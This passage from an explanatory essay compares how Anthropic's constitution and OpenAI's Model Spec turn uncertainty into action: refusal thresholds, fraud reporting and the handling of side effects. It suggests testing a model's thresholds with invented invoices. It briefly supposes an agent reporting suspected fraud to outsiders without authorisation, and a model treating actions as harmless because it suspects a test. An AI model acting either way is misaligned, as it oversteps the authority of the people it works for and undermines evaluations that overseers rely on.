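The document also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These apply only in "flagrant cases", where Claude knows that it would be doing the prohibited thing or thinks this "quite likely". This high standard limits only the rule that allows no exceptions. In less certain cases, Claude is supposed to use its judgement and may still refuse. This matters because the worse the harm, the less probable it needs to be for refusal to make sense.

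Anthropic comes closest to giving a number in a thought experiment about everyone who might plausibly send Claude the same message. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to do harm. By Kaplan's formula, refusing at one in a thousand means treating help for a harmful sender as at least 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Anthropic offers these figures as illustrations and does not assign them to particular tasks.

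Whether an agent may report suspected fraud to outsiders depends on its authority to do so, however strong its evidence. Anthropic wants Claude, at least for now, to rule out reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for AI whistleblowers. Without authorisation, an agent that is 99% sure of a fraud may therefore raise its concerns with the people it works for, or refuse to continue, but may not call the police.

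The October version of OpenAI's comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), tells a model to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict, and to take "extra care" with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file. It also includes small presumptions. For example, if it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should assume that the earlier conversation is still relevant "when plausible". For an agent that makes scheduled payments, "inaction" could mean either withholding the money or letting it go out.

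On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a rule that works as a strong presumption. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task shows signs of being a test. A model that is 99% sure it is in a simulation must still behave as if it were not. This is easy to defend because unnecessary care in a test wastes little, while carelessness with a real company's accounts could do great damage. It also means nobody has to rely on the model's estimate of whether it is in a test.

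The revision also moved the section on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. In the fraud example, the user may be the fraudster, so a company should put its own payment rules in the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's.

One example in the new document is very close to the ladder. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes it as an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying if the bank details have changed. To apply this rule, the agent only needs to know that the account is new, not how likely fraud is. On the invented costs above, the rule is right if more than about one in 1,600 such changes is fraudulent, although pausing would be better still if the figure is above one in 180. But this is an easy case, because checking costs little and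 the possible loss is large. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. This case would be harder if the payment were due within the hour and nobody were available to confirm the account.

None of these phrases comes with a probability or an error-cost ratio. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany observes that many parts of Anthropic's document offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though it does give concrete considerations and examples. Avoiding a single number makes sense because the same model writes poems, pays invoices and answers medical questions, and no figure would suit all three. But if paediatricians cannot agree on "reasonable suspicion", different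 models, or even versions of one model, probably won't all interpret "quite likely" the same way.

A company can find out how a model applies such words without asking it for a percentage. It could give the model several hundred invented invoices in which the clues make fraud anywhere from 0.1% to 99% likely, and record when the model asks, pauses, alerts or blocks. Fitting a curve to the results, as Teitcher did with mock jurors' verdicts, would show the threshold the model applies to each step. The company could then compare these thresholds with its own costs. The published rules may not match the model's behaviour, since OpenAI warned in the October 2025 version that its models did not yet fully reflect the document.
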